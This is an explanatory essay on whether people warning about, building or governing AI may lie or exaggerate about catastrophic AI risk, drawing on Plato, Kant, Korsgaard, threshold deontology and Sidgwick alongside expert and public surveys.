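# Noble lies and strategic dishonesty in communicating catastrophic AI risk

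## What is a noble lie, and who might tell one about AI?

A noble lie is a deception meant for the good of the people deceived or for the common good. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, where the founders of an ideal city teach its citizens a false story about their origins. Noble lies could also be told about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute to mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. The people who warn of that risk, build the systems or govern them all want the public to respond in a particular way, and any of them might get closer to that response by saying something they don't believe.

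Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a legislator with the deciding vote on a safety bill asks for her estimate. She thinks the bill would help, and she knows from his staff that he will back it if she says 50% and drop it if she says anything lower.

### Four answers to the legislator

The researcher can tell the legislator "fifty per cent" when she believes that figure is false. This would be a lie under the definition that the philosopher James Edwin Mahon calls traditional in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under that definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre that Mahon uses as an example, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery.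 The prisoner has lied because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, even though the comrade happens to be there. The lie doesn't have to succeed either, so the researcher has lied even if the legislator doesn't believe her.

Later events cannot prove an estimate of "fifty per cent" false, since it is compatible with both a catastrophe and the absence of one. But a researcher who gives that estimate without believing it misreports her own belief. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, think the lie lies in this misreport, because the liar intends her hearer to think that she believes what she says.

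Or she can answer, "There are people in my field who put it at fifty per cent or more." This is true, and she hopes he will conclude that she is one of them. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. She misleads him on purpose without saying anything she thinks is false. In one of Mahon's cases, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

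Suppose instead that she declines to give a number. On the traditional definition she is not lying, because she has made no statement, but some writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, count withholding information with intent to deceive as a lie. Whether she deceives the legislator depends on what he already thinks and on her purpose. If he arrives with no figure in mind and leaves with none, he is ignorant, which Mahon distinguishes from being in error, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. But if an adviser has told the legislator that the experts call it a coin toss, and she keeps quiet so that he will go on believing this, she deceives him.

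The frank answer is "about ten per cent, though some colleagues say far less and some far more, and none of us has a good way to estimate it". She may add that ten per cent is a lot, and that waiting for fifty makes little sense when the possible loss is this large, but he may still drop the bill.

Exaggeration can take more than one of these forms, such as giving a false number or carefully choosing which colleague to quote. A speaker exaggerates when she presents a danger as more likely, nearer or better proven than she believes it to be. She can understate a danger in the same ways.

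A speaker may also say "fifty per cent" without having asked herself what she believes. Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, which Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, explains as indifference to the truth of what one says. Bullshit is close to lying. Carson counts a statement as insincere if the speaker doesn't believe it, even if she doesn't think it false either, and Seana Shiffrin, whom Mahon quotes, holds that agnostics who assert something without qualification tell lies. That standard is demanding for AI risk, since many experts on the subject admit that they are guessing.

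If the researcher has persuaded herself on thin evidence that the chance really is 50%, she is overconfident but not lying, because she tells the legislator what she believes. She may be careless, and she may do as much damage as a liar would. Mahon gives the example of George, who claims that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The claim is false, but George is not lying if he believes it.

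### Plato's myth of the metals

In Book III of the *Republic* (414b–415d), Socrates asks how the founders of a just city could get its people to care for it and accept their places in it. He proposes a single noble lie, which he is plainly embarrassed to tell. The citizens are to learn that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that the earth actually formed them underground, along with their weapons and tools, and then gave birth to them. They must therefore defend the land as their mother and be loyal to one another as siblings. They are also to learn that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist the rulers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but a golden parent may have a bronze child. The rulers must send that child down to the craftsmen, and raise up a golden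 child born among craftsmen, because an oracle foretells that the city will be ruined when someone with iron or bronze in them guards it.

Socrates wants the whole city to believe the story, ideally including the rulers, but if not them, then everyone else. Glaucon tells him he sees no way to convince the first generation, though their descendants might believe it. Earlier (389b–c), Socrates compares falsehood to a drug that only doctors should handle. He says rulers may lie for the city's benefit, but a private citizen who lies to the rulers does wrong. Translators disagree about the phrase "noble lie", since *pseudos* can mean a fiction as well as a lie, and *gennaion* can mean "grand" or "well-born".

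Plato's founders want a belief that will last for generations and lead people to accept a social order, while the researcher wants to alarm one man until he has voted. In both cases, the teller claims to know what is good for the listeners and does not trust them to reach it if told the truth.

One way to excuse such a ruler is to redefine "lie". Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge for himself. On his view, someone with authority over all of a person's rights may set this one aside, and so does not lie when he says something false for the public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find this definition lax because it excuses deceptions that would otherwise be open to censure. The traditional definition is more useful here because it separates the question of whether a statement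 is a lie from the question of whether telling it was right.

### How far the experts disagree

Ten per cent is also the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, which has polled the field since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. They estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", though some people leave out disempowerment when they quote the result. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies,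 who publish less than they used to.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from an audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event. The organisers took the question from the AI Impacts survey and changed the wording slightly.

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk also depend on the outcome being estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The respondents included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives their estimates. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study used a far looser definition of catastrophe.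 IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the highest single figure.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
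| AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Insider.gr |
| Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% | Insider.gr |
| MIT expert panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated kind of risk | NDTV Profit |

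Individual estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gathers figures from other lists, some of them older. The estimate from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is less than 0.01%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gives 20%, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano 46%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. A Swedish newspaper found a similar division among 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university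 in Gothenburg, put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought too little is known for any estimate.

Disagreement among AI researchers about the risk of catastrophe makes dishonest estimates hard to detect. If a structural engineer gave a bridge a 50% chance of collapse when all her colleagues said 1%, the town council would have reason to suspect her. An AI researcher who says 50% doesn't stand out in the same way, whether or not she believes it, because other respected researchers give similar estimates.

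An inflated estimate of AI risk is harder to detect when many honest speakers also give high estimates. As a rough calculation, suppose that one speaker in ten would inflate the number for effect and would always name 25% or more. In the AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents went that high. If honest speakers answer as those respondents did, the chance that someone who names such a number is inflating it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26), or about 30%. In a field where only 1% of honest speakers would go that high, the chance is about 92%. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but halving it still leaves a wide gap between the two results.

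Varying definitions of "catastrophe" also make it easier to mislead people. "Experts see a chance of more than 20% of an AI catastrophe by 2030" fairly reports the MIT panel's highest figure, but a listener who pictures human extinction will badly misunderstand it.

It is also easy to accuse someone of dishonesty wrongly, because a colleague who sincerely puts the risk at 80% can seem dishonest to a person who thinks it is 1%. Good evidence of dishonesty therefore has to come from what the speaker says or writes elsewhere, such as a private estimate that contradicts the public one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, made this kind of accusation. He wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, they understate the danger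 in public. But his evidence, as International Business Times reports it, is his own account of what he heard, and the executives could have expressed fear to colleagues and still given journalists their considered view.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Advocates campaign for a response to the risk. Aaron Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans). He said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". An advocate who overstates the danger may win attention, donations and votes. One who privately expects the worst may understate it, speaking of "serious risks" so that officials will keep meeting with them.

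Researchers gain grants and prestige for their field when the danger looks large. They can also lose a job, or access to a company's systems, by sounding too alarmed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their doubt about METR's position is not evidence that METR softened its findings.

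AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger of AI and to play it down. Talk of danger can make a product look powerful, and TVW notes sceptics' worry that it may also bring rules that small rivals cannot afford. Reassurance keeps customers calm and regulators away. The suspicion that companies exaggerate often comes with the claim that fear of extinction has increased investment in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence that it did. They offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed raised the concern.

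Companies can also withhold. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. A visible redaction leaves readers ignorant and lets them know it, so it does not deceive them in itself, though they have no means of checking the reason. (Some true information is dangerous to spread at all, which gives a speaker a different ground for silence.)

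A government might overstate the danger to justify new powers and spending, or understate it to protect an industry, avoid panic or keep pace with a rival. President Donald Trump has stressed the importance of beating China in AI and has signed orders to limit regulation by the states. He has also preferred a voluntary arrangement, in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release, to a strict mandate. A government with these aims has a motive to keep alarm low, but it may also believe everything it says, as may any other speaker with something to gain.

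### The argument from urgency

Someone defending the researcher's lie would probably begin with the stakes. If the bill would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save eighty million of the roughly eight billion people alive in expectation, without counting anyone not yet born. The defender could argue that telling one legislator one false number seems small in comparison.

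The defender would then argue that time is short. In November 2026 Mother Jones collected remarks from some of the most alarmed people in the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, in 2027. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine adds that even most people who share these fears think in terms of a few years, and that many of their premises remain in dispute.

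In July, a larger group made a milder version of the point. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. None of these people proposed deceiving anyone, but a defender of the lie could use their timelines to argue that honest persuasion may work too slowly if the decisive years are close. Liars may also lose the public's trust only after the decision that mattered has been made.

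The last premise, that the public is not paying attention, is the shakiest. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that figure and adds that, in the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In September 2026 a second poll also found that most Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), and a third found that they favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).

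People have heard the warning, and many accept it. Half the public already thinks destruction is likely, so a false estimate of fifty per cent would tell them little new. A defender of the lie can still argue that people don't act on the warning and that a more frightening number might move them to. The lie is more likely to work on a legislator who has set a risk threshold for acting and is waiting for an estimate.

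The argument that vast stakes and little time justify lying can support reassuring lies as well as alarming ones. An official who is convinced that the real catastrophe would be losing the AI race to a rival power can use it to defend lying about how safe AI is.

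## Can preventing a catastrophe justify a lie?

Most people think it is plainly right to lie to a killer who asks whether the friend he means to kill is hiding in your house. A defender of the researcher's lie can argue that if you may deceive someone to save one life, it would be strange if the researcher could not deceive a legislator to save eight billion.

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected the first step and held that you must not lie even to the killer. Few philosophers accept his conclusion, but in arguing over it they have worked out in some detail why lying to the killer seems right. Those reasons mostly don't apply to lying to legislators and voters.

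### Kant's answer to Constant

The case is much older than Kant. Jens Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant's essay, traces it to Augustine, who praised a bishop for hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Even under torture, the bishop would neither lie nor betray him. Kant took up the case because the French politician Benjamin Constant used it against him. In a 1796 pamphlet, Constant attacked an unnamed "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was in our house. Allen Wood (2012), introducing *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, explains that a note in the German translation identified the philosopher as Kant.

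Constant argued that every duty corresponds to someone's right. We therefore owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. On this view, the householder breaks no duty when he lies to the murderer. Constant added that an unconditional duty of truthfulness would make society impossible.

Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) and considered the hardest form of the case, in which the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no.

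Kant first objected to the phrase "a right to the truth" because truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. Nobody's will decides whether the friend is in the house. But a speaker does control her truthfulness, meaning whether she says what she believes.

Kant then conceded part of Constant's point, agreeing that the householder does the murderer no wrong by lying, because the murderer is unjustly forcing him to speak. But Kant thought the lie wronged mankind in general. A liar does what he can to make people stop believing statements, and every contractual right depends on people believing them. So we owe truthfulness to everyone, whoever is asking. Kant called this duty "a sacred unconditional command of reason".

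Kant next considered who is responsible for the results. If the householder truthfully tells the murderer that his friend is inside, the friend may already have slipped out, or the neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the house. If the householder lies and the friend has slipped out, the murderer may leave, meet the friend in the street and kill him. Kant thought a court could justly hold the liar responsible for that death, even though he could not have foreseen it. It could not blame a householder who had told the truth, because Kant regarded any harm that followed from the truth as an accident.

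Kant concluded that the duty to tell the truth allows no exceptions, because an exception would destroy the universality that makes it a principle. In his view, someone who wants to consider possible exceptions before saying whether he means to tell the truth is already a potential liar.

These arguments are weak as they stand. One lie to a murderer will not shake anyone's faith in contracts. The story of the friend in the street shows that events may surprise us, but that can happen whichever answer the householder gives, and he has to act on what is likely. Timmermann, in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), calls the argument from contracts "woefully inadequate". He notes that Kant had taken it from Johann David Michaelis, a Göttingen theologian who published it in 1750.

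### Four readings of the essay

Kant stated the basic principle of his ethics, the categorical imperative, in several versions. In *The Right to Lie*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) argued that two of them lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a policy that you could not will everyone to follow. Korsgaard treats it as a practical test of whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances did it. Most lies fail this test. A false promise to repay a loan, for example, brings in money only because most borrowers mean what they promise. But the lie to the murderer passes. A murderer who questions a householder must suppose that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so he would still expect a true answer even if everyone lied to murderers.

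The Formula of Humanity requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard's test is whether the other person could assent to what you are doing. Someone you deceive cannot, because she doesn't know what you are doing. A lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift, not accepting the promise. A lie deceives only people who don't know it is a lie, so this formula rules out every lie, including one told to the murderer at the door.

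Korsgaard proposes a two-level theory, which she models on John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for unjust conditions. The Formula of Humanity governs ordinary life, but when following it would make you a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and you may lie. The Formula of Universal Law still binds you even in the worst circumstances.

She also limits who may be lied to. We may lie to resist liars, and lie or use force to resist people who use force, because of the methods these people use. Bad purposes alone are not enough. In one of her examples, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who deserve his money. By her argument you may lie to him too, although you have no good reason to and would do better to tell him you know what he is doing.

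Timmermann finds it odd to make permission to lie depend on the murderer's deceit. In the older versions of the story, the killer comes in openly with a drawn sword, and on this view his openness would protect him from being lied to. Korsgaard has a partial answer, since she also allows a lie when someone extorts a reply by force.

Helga Varden (2010) thinks Kant's essay on lying to a murderer is about justice, meaning what a court may enforce, and that both his critics and most of his defenders have mistaken its subject. She reads it through his book on law, the *Doctrine of Right*, where he says that words generally cannot take away what belongs to other people, because people can choose not to believe what they are told. A lie therefore wrongs a particular person only in special cases, such as slander or a fraudulent contract. The lie to the murderer is a "formal" wrong, which injures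 no individual but is inconsistent with a world in which people can deal rightfully with one another. Formal wrongs become punishable when someone lies to a public authority or on its behalf.

Varden's reading also covers the version of the case that people find most damning, in which a Nazi officer asks whether Jews are hiding in the house. She argues in the Kant Lexicon's *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy* that Nazi Germany was a violent effort to deprive some people of their freedom, and that its officers represented no public authority and had no claim to the truth. She adds that the people who lied to them still did something regrettable and had to learn to live with it.

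*Kant and the right to lie* (Wood, 2011) defends much of what Kant said by narrowing it. In legal contexts, Kant used "declaration" as a technical term for a statement that others are entitled to rely on as true, such as testimony under oath or a term in a contract. A false declaration is a lie, but a false statement that nobody has a right to rely on is only a "falsification" and may be innocent. In his lectures, Kant thought he could answer falsely if an enemy took him by the throat and demanded to know where his money was. Wood objects that the example of the murderer at the door hardly ever fits Kant's principle, because the murderer is not usually entitled to a declaration either.

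Wood offers a better example, in which a witness under oath knows that a truthful answer will lead the jury to convict an innocent friend of murder. Wood thinks the witness should tell the truth unless the trial is a sham. He says that if a witness swore to tell the truth unless lying would produce a more just outcome, a jury could ignore everything that witness said.

Timmermann thinks Kant meant his absolute ban on lying literally, and that reading the essay as being only about law does not soften the ban, since Kant was just as strict about lying in ethics. He also rejects Wood's suggestion elsewhere that Kant exaggerated in his harshest statements to have the right effect on readers. If Kant did, he was deceiving his readers about the ethics of lying. In 1796 Kant had written that there are two kinds of lie: presenting as true what one knows to be untrue, and presenting as certain what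 one knows to be uncertain.

### Where the legislator differs from the murderer

The householder in Constant's story deceives the person who is about to do the killing, whereas the researcher deceives a legislator who threatens nobody and would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. The legislator is more like the friend in the story. A closer parallel would be a householder who tells his friend that the murderer is already on the stairs, when he is still in the street, because the friend won't climb out of the window otherwise. Many people would forgive that lie too, but it is a different kind of lie because it deceives an innocent man for his own good.

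The legislator also has a claim to the truth that the murderer lacks. He asks for the estimate because he has to vote, and he is entitled to rely on an expert's answer. In Wood's terms, her answer comes close to a declaration, and it certainly is one if she gives it under oath to a committee. In Varden's terms, she would be lying to a public authority. The same objection applies to officials who exaggerate or understate the danger when they speak to the public. Wood thinks that Kant and Constant were really arguing about politicians, and that a politician's false declaration wrongs the public even if no single citizen can claim to be its victim.

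On Korsgaard's account, the researcher uses the legislator's reasoning as a tool when she lies to him. She knows he will back the bill if the risk is 50%, so she tells him it is. She might reply that he wants to survive and would thank her if he knew. Korsgaard's answer is that his later approval doesn't matter, because he never had the chance to choose. Even if he is wrong to wait for 50%, the choice is still his, and the researcher may try to change his mind only through honest argument.

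The defender could say that these are the evil circumstances in which Korsgaard lets people depart from the ideal, since companies are endangering everyone and honest people are losing. But the Formula of Universal Law still applies in those circumstances, and the researcher's lie fails it. If every expert who feared a catastrophe exaggerated her estimate to undecided legislators, they would learn to discount what experts told them. A lie to the murderer would still work if everyone told it, because he thinks you don't know who he is, whereas the legislator knows that experts have opinions about his bill and know they are talking to a legislator.

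The murderer is also close and certain to act. By contrast, the researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen, and she can't be sure the bill would help if one were coming.

A reckless AI developer looks more like the murderer. Suppose a company is about to release a system that its own engineers think could help someone start a pandemic, and its managers have hidden the test results from the regulator. The company is creating the danger and deceiving the regulator, but it doesn't intend the deaths, and its managers may believe the system is safe enough. Recklessness is a fault in what the company is doing, so under Korsgaard's limit it would not by itself justify a lie. An engineer whose manager tricks her into helping with the concealment may have grounds to deceive him in return, but that would not entitle her to exaggerate the danger when she talks to newspapers,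 whose readers have done nothing wrong.

Lying to a hostile state can be easier still to justify. The Greek writer Xenophon, whom Timmermann cites, held that a general who deceives an enemy is just, and Varden would say that a regime like Nazi Germany has no claim to the truth at all. Most rivals in AI are not such regimes. In a lecture that Wood quotes, Kant said that when one country breaks the peace, the other may not do so in return, since then no peace would be secure. The same reasoning applies to lying about compliance with an agreement to limit AI. Lies to a foreign government are also hard to confine to that government. A president who announces a nonexistent breakthrough to frighten a rival deceives his own citizens too.

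### Lying once the stakes are high enough

A defender of the lie could grant all this and say that the stakes outweigh it. This is the position of threshold deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes threshold deontologists as holding that such constraints apply up to a point, after which consequences take over. One may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps one may to save a thousand. Applied to deception, the rule is:

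*Deceiving people is wrong unless the harm averted exceeds T.*

The alternative to T is absolutism, which holds that the constraint applies whatever happens. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The saying is usually a figure of speech, but it would describe the researcher's choice literally if her lie were the only way to prevent extinction. Many people think this consequence refutes absolutism, so T has obvious appeal.

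Nobody has a good account of where the threshold T should be set. If it is a thousand lives, critics ask why it isn't nine hundred or two thousand. On one version of the view, T rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it is lower for stepping on a snail than on a baby. Lying to a legislator is a lesser wrong than torture, so T should be lower for it too. Korsgaard thinks the whole approach is unhelpful. It leaves people to decide for themselves how bad is bad enough, and if very bad consequences justify departing from the rule, it's hard to say why slightly bad ones don't.

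AI risk creates a further difficulty, because nobody knows what a given lie will avert. The obvious way to apply the rule is to use expected value, multiplying the number of lives by the chance of saving them. Suppose a more ordinary advocate than the researcher is thinking of exaggerating. She has a one in ten chance of changing a legislator's vote, that vote has a one in ten chance of deciding whether the bill passes, and the bill would lower the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. Her lie then lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive,

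8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000.

Her lie saves 80,000 lives in expectation, eighty times the encyclopedia's example threshold for torture, but it would almost certainly save nobody. The same calculation gives the smallest reduction in the chance of extinction that would justify a lie at different values of T.

| T, in lives | Reduction in the chance of extinction needed to reach T |
|---|---|
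| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 80 million | 1 in 100 |

An advocate with a large following could believe that almost any effective exaggeration exceeds the one-in-8-million threshold. Raising T to a million lives would rule out her exaggerations, but it would also forbid lying to save a city of 900,000 people from certain death. If she counts future generations, even a threshold of 80 million lives is easy to reach. On the expected-value reading, the constraint on lying forbids very little in practice.

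The constraint disappears even faster if T measures the lives in danger. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* describes the threshold as a certain number of lives at risk. In the usual examples, these are the same people whom the forbidden act would save. With AI, the two numbers differ. A 10% chance of extinction puts 800 million lives at risk in expectation, however few of them a given lie would save. If that crosses the threshold, then consequences decide every question connected with AI, including whether to forge test results or blackmail a senator. T must therefore measure the harm that the particular lie would avert.

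Some deontologists would reject the multiplication. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that an agent who can't know that an act is in her power has different actions available to her, so a choice under risk is not just a choice under certainty with the values scaled down. On this view, the householder can save his friend by lying, but the advocate cannot "save 80,000 people by lying". She can only lie in the faint hope of helping to prevent a catastrophe, which is much less clearly excusable.

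Refusing to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its harm has a drawback, because small chances of enormous harm sometimes matter. A government should spend money on tracking asteroids even if a collision is unlikely. But tracking asteroids doesn't require deceiving taxpayers, so a deontologist can let expected value guide government spending without accepting it as a justification for lying.

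### Conditions that would restore the constraint

A threshold deontologist can also keep the multiplication and add conditions.

One condition, necessity, is that the disaster will happen unless someone prevents it. This excludes lies told to guard against a disaster that may never come. The researcher's lie is one of these, because she estimates a 90% chance that there is nothing for it to prevent. But the condition seems too strict, since a person who hears a faint ticking in a suitcase may reasonably lie to clear the room, even if the sound is probably from a clock.

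A second condition is that the lie must have a high chance of success, which would rule out the advocate's lie at one in 100,000. If "high" means better than even, it would also rule out a lie with a 40% chance of preventing extinction, and few people would accept that. The condition is also hard to apply to groups. A thousand advocates might each tell a lie that has almost no effect alone, while their campaign as a whole has a substantial chance of success. Whether the condition ruled out their lies would then depend on whether it was applied to each lie or to the whole campaign.

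A rule that permits lying only to culpable people would protect the legislator and the public, while still allowing lies to the murderer, the deceitful developer and perhaps the hostile state. But it also seems to rule out some acceptable lies. In Plato's *Republic*, a friend who has lent you his weapons goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates and his companion agree that you should neither return them nor tell him the whole truth, although he has done nothing wrong. An exception for people who have temporarily lost their reason would cover him, but not a legislator who wants a higher risk estimate before he acts.

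The last condition is that no honest alternative would work. Kant built this into his example by forcing the householder to say yes or no. In 1798, the philosopher J. G. Fichte thought that people give up on honesty too soon. *Getting at the Root of Evil* (Karin Nisenbaum, 2025) explains his view that the householder should tell the murderer that he is owed no answer, urge him to give up his plan, and warn him that the householder will defend the victim. Fichte suspected that those who prefer to lie are afraid for their own safety. His advice may get the householder killed, but it works well for the researcher, who can explain to the legislator why a 10% chance is enough to act on, bring in colleagues he trusts, or take her case to other members. To justify lying, she would have to show that all of these options had failed or would come too late.

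A lie can satisfy all four conditions. Suppose armed men break into a laboratory, put a gun to an engineer's head and demand to know which server holds the files of a model that can design biological weapons. They will certainly use the model, and she can send them to the wrong machine while the police are on their way. She may lie to them, and nearly everyone would agree, though Kant at his strictest would not. None of the conditions depends on the exact value of T, which hardly matters in her case. They describe a situation very like the case of the murderer and nothing like a campaign to persuade the public.

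People who want to lie will also be tempted to see these conditions as met when they aren't. Wood observes that people readily use the existence of exceptions to excuse themselves when no exception applies, and that those in power are the worst offenders. His examples include the false claims that American and British officials made about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An advocate whose lie falls just short of T is similarly tempted to raise her estimate of the danger until the lie passes, and no one else is in a position to check that estimate.

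### When the lie may raise the risk

In the cases so far, the advocate's lie either helps or does nothing. It could also make extinction more likely, for instance if the frightened legislator decides that his country must build the most powerful AI first. The advocate may not know which of these effects her lie will have.

Let *q* be the chance that her lie moves the risk down, and 1 − *q* the chance that it moves the risk up by the same amount. If the change is one in 100,000 either way, the expected number of lives saved is

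80,000 × (2*q* − 1).

If *q* is 50%, the lie saves nobody in expectation. At 60% it saves 16,000 people, at 51% it saves 1,600, and at 49% it causes 1,600 deaths. Doubt about whether the lie will help or harm therefore reduces the expected number of lives saved, but it doesn't protect the constraint against lying, because an advocate who thinks she is barely more likely to help than to harm still clears a threshold of a thousand. Whether the lie is justified then depends on the difference between 49% and 51%, which nobody can measure for a single statement about AI.

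The rule would also allow an official to lie to reassure people if he is 51% confident that alarm will do more harm than good. He and the advocate can't both be right about the effect of alarm. If both lie to the same public, their lies may cancel out and save no one, and the public will have heard two false accounts from speakers who believed they were justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the outsized influence of tiny chances on moral decisions as a problem for deontologists as well as consequentialists. If a deontologist gives great weight to constraints, a remote chance of breaking one can dominate her decision, just as a remote chance of saving humanity can dominate a consequentialist's. The advocate's arithmetic therefore relies on a contestable theory, as her opponents' arguments do.

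Kant's claim about responsibility, which seems harsh on the householder, makes more sense when no one knows whether the lie will help or harm. On Korsgaard's explanation, someone who answers truthfully leaves the decision to the listener and shares responsibility for the outcome with him, while a liar takes the decision away from him and is responsible for the outcome, good or bad. If the researcher tells the legislator 50% and the bill he passes speeds up the race it was meant to slow, she can't say that he made the choice.

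## Can deceiving the public be right if it must stay secret?

A noble lie works only while its audience doesn't know about it. The researcher who tells the legislator "fifty per cent" can't add that she chose the number because she thought he needed to be frightened. Defending her lie therefore means defending an act that would achieve nothing if done openly. Philosophers use the term *esoteric morality* for the view that some acts are right only if they, or the principles behind them, stay secret.

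### Sidgwick's exceptions

The best-known argument for esoteric morality comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. He distinguished two reasons for breaking a rule such as the one against lying.

Some exceptions would do no harm if everyone made them. For example, a utilitarian may think it right for a man to lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie usefully misleads the questioner, and if people come to distrust everything they hear about how others voted, that only helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so the exception is a more detailed rule that a utilitarian would want everyone to follow.

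Other exceptions do good only while they remain uncommon. Universal celibacy would end the human race, but people see nothing wrong with one man staying celibate, because they can count on most others not to. Sidgwick noticed that lying is different, even though one lie also does little damage in a mostly truthful society. People still want to marry when they agree that celibacy is allowed, but their aversion to lying is a moral conviction that would fade if they agreed that anyone may lie. A liar who relies on lying being uncommon therefore needs other people to keep believing in a rule she breaks.

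Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to anyone, if the person doing it can expect perfect secrecy. He knew that most people reject this idea, and he thought their rejection was useful, because people who believed that secrecy could make an act right would be more willing to hide their wrongdoing. So although he published this doctrine of esoteric morality, he thought it should be kept secret too.

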